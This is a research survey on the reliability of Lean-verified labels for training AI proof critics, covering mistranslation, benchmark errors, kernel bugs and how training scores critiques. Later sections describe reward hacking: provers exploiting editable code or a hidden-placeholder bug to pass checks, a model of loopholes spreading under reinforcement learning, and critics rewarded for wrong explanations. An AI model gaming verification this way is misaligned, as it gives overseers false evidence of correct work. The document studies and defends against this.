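One missing condition can break the match. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives a statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem:

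$$\forall\, a, b, c, n \in \mathbb{N}:\quad n \ge 3 \;\rightarrow\; a^n + b^n \ne c^n$$

Fermat's Last Theorem is about positive integers. A version stated for all natural numbers compiles in Lean, but it is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0 and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

Subtraction causes similar trouble. In Lean, subtracting one natural number from another always gives a natural number, so 2 − 3 is 0. The rule a − b + b = a is then false, because 2 − 3 + 3 is 3. Lean can also prove that n − (n + 1) = 0 for every natural number n, which is false in ordinary arithmetic.

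These mistakes can make labels wrong in either direction. The misstated Fermat theorem has no proof, so a pipeline that treats a failed proof attempt as an error would label a sound English proof "incorrect". The subtraction rule would cause a false English step to be labeled "correct".

### What each measure of faithfulness misses

The simplest measure is to have a model compare the English with the Lean and give a verdict or a score. This needs no preparation, but the model may misread the statement in the same way as the translator, and a bare verdict doesn't show which phrase was mistranslated.

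A stricter measure compares the translation with a reference, a Lean statement that an expert has approved. A program called BEq+ tries to prove that each implies the other. It can fail on a good translation that uses different definitions from the reference. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) gives the example of a "perfect set" in topology. One version of a benchmark spells out the definition, and a later version uses the library's term. Mathematicians use the two interchangeably, but in Lean their equivalence has to be proved.

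Logical equivalence can also be too weak a test, because any two theorems imply each other. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, imagine a translator that writes "prime" for "odd" in the claim that there are infinitely many odd numbers. Lean would accept a proof of the mistranslated claim, which is logically equivalent to the original. A useful test has to limit how much reasoning the proof of equivalence may use.

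Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SHADOWBENCH*, use short proofs prepared in advance. For each problem, experts and a model write a set of "shadows" $S_1, \dots, S_n$, which are smaller theorems that together amount to the intended one. If the theorem is "A implies B and C", the shadows could be "A implies B" and "A implies C". A translation $\hat{T}$ passes if it compiles with a proof and Lean confirms that

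$$\hat{T} \Rightarrow S_i \;\text{ for every } i \qquad\text{and}\qquad S_1 \wedge \dots \wedge S_n \Rightarrow \hat{T}$$

A translation fails the check on the left if it drops C or adds an assumption, and fails the check on the right if it adds a conclusion.

Han and colleagues compared these methods with two mathematicians' judgments of translations that had compiled. The model judges were Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, with three votes each.

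| Method | Share of accepted statements that were faithful | Share of faithful statements accepted | Agreement with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compilation | 17.8% | 100% | 17.8% |
| Vote of model judges | 23.5% | 9.3% | 78.5% |
| BEq+ | 40.0% | 18.6% | 80.6% |
| Shadow checks | 100% | 93.0% | 98.8% |

The last column makes the middle two methods look better than they are. Only 17.8% of these translations were faithful, so a judge that rejected every translation would have agreed with the experts 82.2% of the time, more often than either method did.

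Shadow checks work well, but they need an approved reference for every theorem. A pipeline that labels the steps of new proofs has no such reference, so it usually has to rely on a model judge. References can also be wrong. When Han and colleagues applied their method to ProofNet, a set of undergraduate exercises, they left out the 31% of problems whose references had known faults.

### A right verdict with an incomplete diagnosis

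The most detailed measure compares the English and Lean versions phrase by phrase. In *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization*, Feng, Mao and colleagues (2026) built the FaithAlign benchmark from 460 pairs of English and Lean statements. Four experts spent about eight person-months linking phrases between the two versions and marking each of the 4,982 links as faithful or unfaithful. They also supplied the definitions and conventions that each statement depends on.

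One exercise in a linear algebra textbook shows why that context matters. Early in the book, the author lets F stand for either the real or the complex numbers. ProofNet's Lean version of the exercise covers only the complex numbers, and a reader who sees only the exercise can't detect the omission. Experts on a later project found and corrected it.

GPT-6 Astra was the best of eight models at finding defects. With the full context, its overall verdicts had a balanced accuracy of 93.1%. But it found every defect in only 34.3% of the defective statements, and in 4.5% of those with two or more defects. Its F1 score for locating defects was 47.8%. That score partly depends on selecting the same words as the annotators, who did not always agree.

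A pipeline that discards bad translations needs only the verdict, and 93.1% is a good result for that purpose. But if the pipeline sends bad translations back for revision, the judge has to list every defect, because reporting only one of two would leave the revised statement wrong.

Feng and colleagues also withheld the surrounding context from 146 pairs, a test they call FaithAlign-Gap. Without that context, the right answer for 85 of the pairs depends on how the reader interprets the English, so the correct verdict is "undecidable". GPT-6 Astra gave that verdict only 28.2% of the time, calling the translation unfaithful in 46.3% of cases and faithful in 25.5%. When it had the context for either interpretation, it judged almost every pair correctly, so it could handle the mathematics but did not detect that information was missing. A pipeline that translates one step at a time also removes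 context unless, like FaithSieve, it first writes out what the proof has established.

### How the error rate depends on the mathematics

Mistranslation is fairly rare on elementary material. LeanSide mistranslated 40 of 1,155 steps written by linear algebra students. On ProofNet, the share of translations that compiled was only 2.1 percentage points higher, averaged across 16 models, than the share that passed the shadow checks.

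On the 178 postgraduate and research-level problems in ShadowBench, the best system, Claude Code with Opus 4.8 and a set of Lean tools, produced code that compiled for 61.8% of the problems but passed the shadow checks on only 11.2%. Without the tools, the figures were 20.2% and 2.8%. Search and error messages from Lean therefore improved compilation much more than faithfulness.

Of that system's 110 compiled translations, 20 passed both checks. Another 20 followed from the intended theorem but did not imply it, usually because they left out a conclusion or added an assumption. Five implied the theorem but did not follow from it, and 65 failed both checks. Some of these failures may come from mismatched names, although shadow checks rejected few faithful statements in the comparison with experts.

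These problems are harder partly because they require new definitions. ShadowBench's reference solutions contain an average of 4.5 supporting definitions and lemmas per problem, compared with none in ProofNet. *MathAtlas* (Patel, Arias and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect in about 52,000 definitions, theorems, proofs and exercises from 103 graduate textbooks. The best model tested produced a translation that compiled and appeared faithful for 9.8% of theorems and exercises and 16.7% of definitions. On about 700 items that rest on the longest chains of earlier definitions, the best result was 2.6%. The tests used small and medium-sized open models, so the strongest models of late 2026 would probably do better.

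Other errors arise in projects that mathematicians run themselves. *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (Venturim, Silva and colleagues, 2026) presents LeanTrail, a tool that compares a paper with the Lean code that formalizes it. A model decides whether each Lean statement matches the paper. A separate program checks whether the proof is complete, and the model never sees its output. One theorem in their test requires a single constant c that works for every set A and size N. The Lean version lets c depend on A and N, which makes the result much weaker. Another Lean statement matches its lemma exactly but relies on a result whose proof is incomplete because it contains a `sorry`.

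LeanTrail assigned the right status to about 92% of 98 definitions and theorems from three projects. But 50 of them had no counterpart, and the Lean statement fully matched the paper for only 12, so the figure gives little information about the hardest cases.

### Errors in the benchmarks themselves

A Lean benchmark can be wrong even though Lean checks every solution, but people who test provers often assume it can't be. Ammanamanchi and colleagues audited five popular benchmarks and their variants, about 10,000 problems in all. Their programs check for common hazards, such as a division with no guarantee that the divisor is nonzero. Lean defines 2/0 as 0, so such a statement compiles and may even be provable.

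The programs raised 4,833 warnings. Most are only suspicions, but 398 (399 in one passage of the paper) come with a mechanical certificate, such as a counterexample to the supposed theorem. These counts don't give an error rate, because many variants contain copies of the same problem, and the programs can't detect when an otherwise sound statement is about the wrong thing.

Some faults make a theorem too easy. One problem asks for an inequality and the cases in which its two sides are equal, but its Lean version contains only the inequality. Another theorem assumes something impossible, so any conclusion follows. Other faults make a theorem false. The stated solution to a problem about the equation x² + y² − 1 = 4xy swaps two variables, so even a perfect translation would preserve the error.

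A formal statement can omit a condition and still be true. Ammanamanchi and colleagues cite an exercise whose Lean version omits the requirement that a vector space be finite-dimensional. They describe the requirement as necessary, but the result also holds for infinite-dimensional spaces, given the axiom of choice, which Lean's standard foundations include. The Lean statement is more general than the exercise, so it is unfaithful, but a "correct" label based on it would still be right.

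### The Navier–Stokes dispute

Even when a Lean theorem matches the English statement exactly, the proof Lean checked may differ from the English proof. OpenAI published an English paper and a Lean formalization of its proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can blow up in finite time. Bastounis and colleagues compared parts of the two and found that they differ.

They point out that people use "autoformalization" for two tasks. One is to find a Lean proof of a theorem whose statement already has a faithful translation, with the English proof as a guide. Any proof that Lean accepts will do, so finding one does not show that the English proof is right. The other task is to translate every definition, claim and argument without changing its meaning.

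One of their examples is the claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is at least 0 whenever x is at least −1. A flawed English proof factors the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the polynomial equals 1. When a user asked GPT-6 Astra to write this argument in Lean, it returned a valid proof with the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), which is another case of repair during translation.

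Their main example from the Navier–Stokes paper is an estimate for a function F on a two-dimensional torus. The paper bounds m derivatives of a related function using m + 4 derivatives of F. The closest Lean theorem uses m + 5, which is a weaker result. The English argument counts powers of the frequency k. Taking m derivatives costs m powers, inverting an operator costs one more, and m + 4 derivatives of F give back m + 4:

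$$(1+|k|)^{\,m}\cdot(1+|k|)\cdot(1+|k|)^{-(m+4)} = (1+|k|)^{-3}$$

The sum of these terms over all frequencies is finite in two dimensions, so the paper's estimate appears to be sound. The mismatch arises because the Lean proof reuses a general lemma that needs one more derivative. Lean has therefore not checked the estimate that the paper states.

In another case, the paper and the Lean code bound the same pressure term by different quantities, using different arguments. Bastounis and colleagues object to this mismatch between the two texts. They accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem, and they do not say that the English proof is wrong.

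For training a critic, how much of the English proof Lean has checked depends on how much of it matches the Lean version:

| What matches | What Lean's acceptance shows about the English proof |
|---|---|
| Nothing anyone has confirmed | Nothing |
| The theorem | The theorem is true, but its proof may be wrong |
| The theorem and the claim in each step | Every claim is true, but the reasons given may be wrong |
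| The theorem, the claims and the reasons for them | The proof is sound |

A label for a whole proof must meet the standard in the last row. The Navier–Stokes formalization is impressive, but in the places where Bastounis and colleagues found differences, it meets only the standard in the row for the theorem.

### Does a theorem rule out reliable translation?

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that faithful translation is harder than any computational problem. Their argument starts from a strange textbook passage. Take a list $p_0, p_1, \dots$ of all polynomials with integer coefficients in the variables $n, x_1, \dots, x_k$. For some particular e, let $n_e$ be the smallest natural number n for which

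$$p_e(n, x_1, \dots, x_k) = 0$$

has no solution in natural numbers. Then set $r_e = 1/(n_e + 1)$. The textbook remarks that $(r_e + 1)^2 = r_e^2 + 2r_e + 1$.

The algebra is trivial, but $n_e$ may not exist. If the polynomial is $x_1 + x_2 - n$, there is a solution for every $n$ ($x_1 = n$ and $x_2 = 0$), so the textbook's remark describes a number that does not exist. A careless Lean version still compiles, because Lean's function for the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty.

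On this view, a faithful translator must refuse to translate the remark if $n_e$ does not exist. Bastounis and colleagues prove that, for k of at least 9, no algorithm can decide whether $n_e$ exists for every e. The proof relies on the fact that an equation in nine unknowns can encode whether a given program halts on input n. With the right polynomial, $n_e$ exists exactly when the program runs forever on at least one input. Deciding that is harder than deciding whether a program halts on one given input (the halting problem), which is already undecidable. Adding more layers of "for every" and "there exists" to the definition makes the problem harder still, without limit.

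The theorem is correct, but the conclusion about translation assumes a translator that answers every case and never makes a mistake. The theorem doesn't apply to a system that may answer "inconclusive", as FaithSieve does. It also concerns an infinite family of passages. For any finite set of textbooks, a table of the right answers exists, even if nobody knows how to compute it.

The most doubtful assumption is that a translator has to know whether $n_e$ exists, since it could begin the Lean statement with "if $n_e$ exists, then" without deciding. This arguably changes the meaning, because the textbook takes the existence of $n_e$ for granted, but a reader of the Lean version would at least see that assumption.

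A worst-case theorem like this doesn't measure how often translators make errors in practice. The rate could be one sentence in a million or one in two, and only tests on ordinary texts can show which is closer. But the example helps explain a common fault. Mathematicians often assume, without saying so, that a limit exists or a divisor isn't zero, and Lean's default values can hide the cases where that assumption is false.

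### Buzzard's tests and OpenAI's 722 papers

Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) recounts that on October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers with new results across mathematics. Its models spent an average of three hours on each. Many of the papers came with Lean code, and Buzzard wrote his post partly to explain what that code establishes.

He proposes four questions to ask before trusting a Lean repository, especially one written by AI:

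- Does the Lean statement match the English one?
- Does the code compile?
- Does the proof use only the axioms it is supposed to use?
- Does a second, independent kernel accept it?

A computer can answer the last three, although compiling may take a lot of hardware. Buzzard's own machine ran out of memory on Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, so Anthropic lent him one with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. The question about matching still needs a person or a model that can read Lean.

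By Buzzard's count, 290 of OpenAI's theorems came with Lean code. For about 38 of these, or 13%, the code does not state the main theorem of the paper. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI never said that the code covered every main result, so these are gaps in coverage, not mistranslations. But a pipeline that labeled a whole paper "correct" because its Lean code compiled would be applying that label to main theorems that Lean had not checked.

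Nobody knows how many of the other theorems are really mistranslated. Four days after the release, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) wrote in *On mass-produced math* that no one had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. A month later, Buzzard wrote that people had still not applied his tests systematically, though he had no reason to expect failures. OpenAI has withdrawn three papers because of a sign error, and none of them had Lean code.

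Similar gaps appear elsewhere. In December 2026 OpenAI released a Lean proof of a counterexample to the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which concerns the shape of four-dimensional spheres. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026), the Lean proof covers one counterexample, while the six papers released with it also state that there are infinitely many. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes a website that used Buzzard's questions to check its own 26 Lean files. Six kernels accepted all the files, but 13 statements on the site were stronger than what the files proved.

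Checking that a formal statement matches the informal one can be a large job. Axiom, an AI company, has a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, and the theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who had carefully checked them all. He thinks the proof's existence is the best evidence that the statement is right, since a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false.

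### A critic for the critic's labels

If people can't read every translation, a model has to. CriticLean is a critic trained to check whether an English statement matches its Lean translation, whereas the critics that LeanPRM trains take only an English proof as input.

Patel and colleagues tested CriticLean on MA-Align, a set of 200 hand-labeled translations of graduate-level theorems and definitions. The larger, 32-billion-parameter version scored 86.4% on CriticLean's own benchmark but only 80% on the definitions in MA-Align and 75% on the theorems and exercises. GPT-5.2, prompted with examples from the same textbooks, scored 86% and 80%, respectively. Patel and colleagues still used CriticLean to measure faithfulness in MathAtlas because GPT-5.2 was expensive and proprietary. The success rates they report for models translating MathAtlas are therefore estimates based on CriticLean's output.

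Labels for proof critics can have the same circular basis. Lean's verdict replaces a model's opinion about the proof, but another model's opinion decides whether the verdict applies to the English text. That opinion is worth less when most translations are bad. Suppose a judge is right 75% of the time on both faithful and unfaithful translations. If 80% of the translations are faithful, then the share of accepted ones that are faithful is

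$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.75}{0.8 \times 0.75 + 0.2 \times 0.25} \approx 92\%$$

If only 20% are faithful, as on research-level problems, the share falls to 43%. A judge that is useful for school algebra can therefore be nearly useless for the mathematics that people most need help checking.

In spring 2026 Meta announced that it had translated 26 textbooks into Lean, with other AI systems doing most of the checks that the translations were faithful. According to the announcement, 56% of the target statements in one of the books had Lean versions. Bastounis and colleagues quote a Lean user, Jack McCarthy, who could not find any Lean version in that book without a fatal error.

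### What limits the damage

The circularity is only partial, because comparing two statements is usually easier than judging a proof. A person who could never read 13 million lines of Lean may be able to read the statement at the end. Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor, in *A Beginner's Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean*, advise mathematicians to learn to read Lean statements even if models write all their code. Reading the statements is practical for a paper's main theorem, but less so for the thousands of small claims in a training set.

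Lean also catches some mistranslations. If a bad translation makes a true claim false, every attempt to prove it will fail, and the pipeline may find a counterexample. The pipeline can then discard or retranslate the step, provided it does not treat the failure as an error in the English.

An unfaithful translation produces a wrong label only if Lean's result on the formal claim differs from the right answer about the English one. The Navier–Stokes estimate and the exercise about vector spaces would both get the right label, even though Lean checked a different claim. Label errors should therefore be rarer than mistranslations, but nobody has measured how much rarer.

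FoVer and LeanPRM avoid part of the problem by starting from formal text, though LeanPRM still needs a model to confirm that the English and the Lean match.

Finally, developers can choose a judge by the kind of mistake it makes. In the LeanTrail tests, GPT-6 Sol never labeled a partial match as a full one, but it recognized only about half of the seven theorems and definitions that had been faithfully and completely formalized in Lean. Gemini 3.8 Flash recognized 86% of them, but about 18% of the items it labeled as completely formalized were not. With so few items, these percentages are rough. The stricter judge is usually the better choice for training labels, since a discarded example only has to be replaced.

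## Can the proof checker itself be wrong?

In July 2026, Lean accepted an invalid disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers, because of a bug in Lean's kernel. The developers fixed the bug quickly, but AI systems have become good at finding such bugs, and rewarding a model for passing Lean's check also rewards it for exploiting them. In a critic's training data, such a bug would put "correct" labels on bad proofs, and these labels are otherwise more reliable than "incorrect" ones.

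### What has to be right

When Lean accepts a proof, the formal theorem holds provided that five things are right:

| What has to be right | What can go wrong | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| The logic | Its rules lead to a contradiction, so every statement has a proof | Mathematical results comparing it with set theory |
| The kernel | The program skips a check that the logic requires | A second kernel by different programmers |
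| The compiler and runtime | The kernel's source code is right, but the computer runs it wrongly | A kernel built with different tools |
| The axioms | The proof relies on a placeholder or a false assumption | A list of every axiom used |
| The checking procedure | The kernel checks a different theorem, or none | A comparison with a trusted copy of the theorem |

A flaw in the logic would be the worst of these, because fixing the software would not help, but it is also the least likely. Hales cites a 1997 paper by Benjamin Werner that shows how to translate ordinary set theory into the kind of type theory Lean uses, and a version of that type theory back into set theory with extra axioms. These axioms assert that inaccessible cardinals, which are extremely large infinite sets, exist. Lean's logic was already known to be consistent exactly when set theory with infinitely many inaccessible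 cardinals is. In *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, Bresolin and Mamino (2026) prove that the two systems also have the same theorems in second-order arithmetic, the language of whole numbers and sets of whole numbers.

Kernel bugs are more common. *Lean4Lean* (2024) describes a project to write a Lean kernel in Lean and prove it correct. Early work on that proof already exposed one soundness bug, a bug that can let the kernel accept a false theorem.

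The code underneath the kernel can also fail. In September 2026, Trail of Bits reported a bug in the low-level function that Lean uses to extract parts of a text string. The bug let a nonsensical "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem appear in the editor with the blue marks of a checked theorem, although the kernel's logic was not the cause. It affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1.

Most Lean proofs need at most three axioms: the axiom of choice and two technical rules about equality. Lean treats the placeholder `sorry` as a further axiom, so the list of axioms a proof uses shows whether it depends on an unfinished lemma. The Lean Language Reference says that the blue marks don't show this. The list also shows whether a proof uses native evaluation, in which the compiler runs a calculation and Lean accepts the result without a proof. Native evaluation is fast, but it requires trusting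 the whole compiler as well as the kernel.

The checking procedure can fail even when every other part works. Rute (2025), in *A better Lean checker*, points out that a file can change the meaning of the plus sign before it states a theorem. Lean then displays an equation that looks false, but the kernel correctly accepts it because it is true under the new meaning. Listing the axioms the proof uses doesn't reveal the problem, because none of them are bad.

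Lean's *Comparator* tool guards against malicious proofs. Someone writes the intended theorem in a trusted file. The tool builds the submitted proof in a sandbox, isolated from the rest of the computer, and exports the result as plain data. It then checks that the theorem and all the definitions in its statement match the trusted file, that the proof uses only permitted axioms, and that the kernel accepts it. The Lean Language Reference recommends Comparator for any proof that may be malicious, including AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed. Nearly every proof in a training set for critics is one of these.

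### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add 1 when it is odd.

On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" that contained no placeholders. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction and reported the bug. Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), writes in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the developers pushed a fix one hour after the report. A patched version of Lean came out the same day.

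The bug was in the kernel's handling of nested inductive types, which are data structures such as a tree whose branches form a list of smaller trees. In some cases the kernel failed to check part of the definition. Lean's ordinary front end does check that part, so only a program that sends the definition straight to the kernel could exploit the bug. De Moura stresses that the error was in the implementation, not in Lean's underlying theory.

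The disproof also passed nanoda, an independent kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in a different language, Rust. Nanoda didn't have the same bug, but it had an unrelated one that Jeremy Chen had reported. That bug had been fixed a week earlier, but the version that checked Kumar's repository predated the fix. The disproof therefore had to exploit both bugs at once. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda. Another Lean developer, Joachim Breitner, suggested that both bugs surfaced at about the same time because models had become strong enough to find them.

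Comparator did not protect against the bug if it ran only the official kernel. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), the release note for the fix, warns that the bug worked even against comparator. An earlier kernel bug was less serious because exploiting it required running a malicious program in the same process as the kernel, which comparator prevents. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), dated July 22, describes that bug, which Patrick Hulin found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol.

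The Lean team then looked for more bugs. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI used an AI system specialized in cybersecurity to search the kernel and found several other programming mistakes, all of which the developers fixed. Like the Collatz bug, these mistakes were reachable only by programs that bypass the front end, and nanoda caught every one.

That last result answers part of a criticism by Paulson (2026), the creator of Isabelle. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, he wrote on July 30 that he knew of no case where an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. Two days later, de Moura reported several, although they came from a deliberate search and not from a false proof that someone had put forward.

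Paulson's other objection, that Lean's kernel has built-in rules for complicated data structures, still applies. Isabelle constructs these structures outside its kernel from a few basic principles. This takes more work, but a mistake in the construction can't produce a contradiction. Paulson acknowledges that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too, and recommends the simpler systems HOL Light and HOL4 to anyone whose main concern is soundness.

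### Five kernels, one with a consistency proof

In October, Lean gained a command that exports a project and rechecks it with the official kernel inside a sandbox (de Moura, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, 2026). A stricter mode also runs four other kernels: nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche and con-ron. This mode includes a version of the official kernel that stops when it detects corrupted memory, which might cause the ordinary version to give a wrong answer.

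Con-leche is the first Lean kernel both written in Lean and proved consistent. Claude models wrote the kernel and the proof under Breitner's close supervision. The proof shows that whatever con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, meaning that mathematicians can interpret all of it as true statements about sets. A contradiction has no such interpretation, so con-leche can't accept a proof of one.

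This rules out programming mistakes like the one behind the Collatz disproof, but it leaves four things open:

- The proof assumes that the set theory is consistent. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, because by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, Lean's logic can't prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent.
- The official kernel checked the proof, so a bug there could in principle have let a faulty consistency proof through.
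- The proof covers con-leche's source code but not the compiler and runtime that turn it into a working program.
- Consistency has no bearing on whether the procedure gave the kernel the right theorem, or whether that theorem matches the English.

Con-ron guards against bugs in the compiler and runtime. Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust and to prove that the translation follows the same checking method. The Rust compiler is unlikely to contain the same bug as Lean's, so at least one of the two checkers would probably reject a false proof.

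### Placeholders in LeanPRM

Unfiltered proofs are a more ordinary risk to training data than a kernel bug. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues did not filter the Lean half of their proofs for the placeholders `sorry` and `admit`, or for `native_decide`, the command for native evaluation. At least one of these terms appears in 605 of the 10,634 proofs, or about 6%. Only one training proof labeled "correct" contains an explicit `sorry`, and the team left it in. The sound proofs in the validation and benchmark sets contain no explicit placeholders. The search did not cover the lemmas the proofs depend on.

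Placeholders in flawed proofs could matter more. LeanPRM labels every step before the first failure "correct", and Lean accepts a step that ends in `sorry` with only a warning. Unless the reviewing model flags the placeholder, that step gets a "correct" label even though Lean hasn't verified it. The figure of 605 doesn't show how often this happens, but it means that at most 604 of the 4,264 flawed proofs, or 14%, could be affected. The real number is probably lower because the count includes native evaluation. Listing the axioms of each complete proof and searching the text of each failed one would find most of these cases with little effort.

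A rare kernel bug would do even less harm to a fixed data set like this one. If Lean wrongly accepted one proof in 10,000, the 6,370 proofs that LeanPRM labels "correct" would include about 0.6 false acceptances on average, a far smaller problem than the sound steps labeled "incorrect".

### Why a rare loophole can spread during training

The calculation changes when a model is rewarded for passing the check. Suppose a model writes many proofs, a program keeps those that pass, and the model then trains until its new attempts resemble the ones that were kept. Let $q$ be the share of attempts that use a loophole, which always passes, and let $s$ be the share of honest attempts that pass. After one round, the new share $q'$ satisfies

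$$\frac{q'}{1-q'} = \frac{1}{s}\cdot\frac{q}{1-q}$$

If one attempt in 10,000 uses the loophole and 20% of honest attempts pass, the odds of using it grow fivefold each round. After six rounds, about 61% of attempts use it. If 90% of honest attempts pass, the share after six rounds is still only about 0.02%. Loopholes therefore spread fastest on hard theorems, where honest attempts seldom pass. Real training is less tidy than this. A model can learn to use a loophole without intending to cheat if it finds one by chance and is rewarded for it.

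Something similar happened to *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026), a model trained to write Lean proofs. Around the 80th step of reinforcement learning, the share of its attempts that passed jumped. The training program checked the syntax and the target theorem's definition but let the model edit the surrounding code, which the model had learned to exploit. The developers added a stricter inspection of the code and resumed training from step 80, which largely stopped the cheating. The sudden jump revealed this loophole, and it would be harder to notice one that the model came to exploit gradually.

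In an earlier case, at least three of DeepSeek-Prover-V2's published proofs depended on a bug in Lean's front end, according to Ammanamanchi and colleagues. The bug, since fixed, let a proof rely on a hidden placeholder without the usual warning, so the theorem never went through the normal kernel check. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) reports that an audit of three provers found successful proofs of this kind only from the 7B version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and only on one benchmark, so the behavior was rare, but it persisted after training.

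LeanPRM avoids most of this danger because its writing model gets no feedback from Lean and its critic trains on stored labels, so neither can learn to exploit the checker through trial and error. The writing model could still have picked up an exploit in earlier training, as DeepSeek-Prover-V2 did, and a future pipeline that rewarded its writing model for passing Lean would lose this protection. Bad proofs that exploited the checker would enter the data labeled "correct", and because they would share a pattern, a critic could learn to accept the prose that accompanies it.

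### How much confidence is reasonable?

On Xena, Buzzard rejects two extreme reactions to the Lean code that came with many of OpenAI's 722 papers. One is that a paper with Lean code must be correct. The other is that passing Lean's check means little, because the kernel has had a soundness bug and AI systems exploit their rewards.

We have good reason to trust the kernel on ordinary proofs. The kernel bugs in the developers' accounts of July and early August all required programs that attack the kernel in unusual ways, whereas LeanPRM's proofs consist of ordinary tactics. A false proof now also has to get past several kernels, one of which has a consistency proof.

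Everything around the kernel gives more reason for worry than the kernel itself. Rute notes that the DeepSeek loophole needed only an everyday tactic, and that a similar bug in a more powerful tactic might produce proofs that no reader would find suspicious. Independent kernels also protect less well against a model that searches for loopholes than against accidents, since the Collatz disproof combined unrelated bugs in two of them.

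Strict checking is also slow. In the 2025 discussion that Rute started, Bailey argued that rechecking everything a proof depends on was unsuitable inside a training loop. Con-leche can now check all of mathlib in about 100 seconds, but doing that for each of the 256,000 responses in LeanPRM's critic training would take one machine almost 300 days. Trainers can avoid most of this work by checking the library once and then rechecking only the new proofs that passed the ordinary check. If the kernels disagree about a proof, the safest course is to withhold the reward and have someone find out why.

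## Does training test the critique or only the verdict?

Even a perfect proof checker would supply only part of what a critic should learn. Lean shows whether a formal proof fails and at which step, but a useful critique also explains the fault, and most training methods don't score the explanation.

### Three critiques with the same reward

Consider the theorem that if a real number x satisfies x² = 3x, then x is at most 3. A flawed proof might go like this:

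1. Since x² is x · x, the assumption gives x · x = 3 · x.
2. Dividing both sides by x gives x = 3.
3. Therefore x is at most 3.

The theorem is true, because x can only be 0 or 3, but step 2 ignores the case x = 0. Suppose three critics all reject the proof, label step 1 correct and label steps 2 and 3 incorrect. They differ only in how they explain the fault in step 2:

| Critique | Explanation | Quality | LeanPRM reward |
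|---|---|---|---|
| A | x may be 0, which satisfies x² = 3x but is not 3. | Right | 1.00 |
| B | x may be negative, and nobody may divide an equation by a negative number. | Wrong | 1.00 |
| C | This step needs more justification. | Too vague to test | 1.00 |

Critique B is wrong twice. Since 3x equals a square, x can't be negative, and dividing an equation by a negative number is allowed.

LeanPRM requires some reasoning but scores only the step labels and the verdict. Its training method applies the reward to every token of the response, including the reasoning. If other responses to this proof earned less, training would make both A's and B's explanations more likely.

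Scoring the labels indirectly discourages some bad reasoning. For example, a critic that objected to every division would lose reward on sound proofs that divide by a nonzero number. But a critic can also recognize a pattern common in bad proofs and then invent a reason for its objection, and it loses no reward for doing so if the label is correct.

The problem is worse when only the verdict counts, as in the ProofVerifier project, because a critic that guesses at random is right half the time. Yang and colleagues saw critics start producing repeated phrases, loops and abrupt verdicts, and some of this text earned a reward because the verdict was right. In the failed runs they inspected, the critics' output often degraded severely within another 5 to 10 updates. They added a second model that withholds the reward from such text. It checks for garbled writing but not for mathematical errors,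 so critique B would pass.

### How often is the reason wrong?

*AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models reject a flawed proof for a bad reason. Experts annotated 888 model-written proofs of university-level results. Eleven models judged the proofs, and a grading model compared their explanations with the experts' notes. On average, the models rejected 57.5% of the flawed proofs, but only 45.2% with an explanation that matched the notes. About one correct rejection in five therefore had a wrong or incomplete explanation. For GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting, the figures were 73.3% and 55.1%, so the explanation was wrong or incomplete in about one correct rejection in four.

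The grading model agreed with human experts 96.7% of the time, so its mistakes probably explain little of the gap. However, a critic that found a real flaw the experts had missed would lose credit. The team also selected proofs on which repeated judgments disagreed, so the gap may be smaller on ordinary proofs.

### Can an explanation carry a verdict without explaining it?

Ananthula and Kumarappan (2026), in *Decodable but Not Faithful*, tested what happens when training ties an explanation to a mechanical verdict. They call an explanation "faithful" if it reflects how the model reached its answer, which is a different sense of the word from the faithfulness of a translation into Lean.

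A language model turns each token it reads into a list of numbers, called a hidden state. Ananthula and Kumarappan average the hidden states over a written explanation, and a small classifier predicts the verdict from that average. Training adjusts the language model to make the classifier's predictions more accurate.

The Lean version used GPT-2, a small model from 2019, trained on 1,000 short proofs about arithmetic, logic and lists, each paired with an explanation and Lean's verdict. The classifier reached 100% accuracy, compared with about 50% when training left out this objective. In 200 test cases, the explanations were then swapped, so that a proof Lean accepts came with an explanation of why it fails, or the reverse. The classifier followed the explanation in nearly every case. A classifier that read the hidden states over the proof followed the proof.

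The explanations came from small sets of stock sentences, so the classifier could have reached the perfect score just by learning which sentences go with which verdict.

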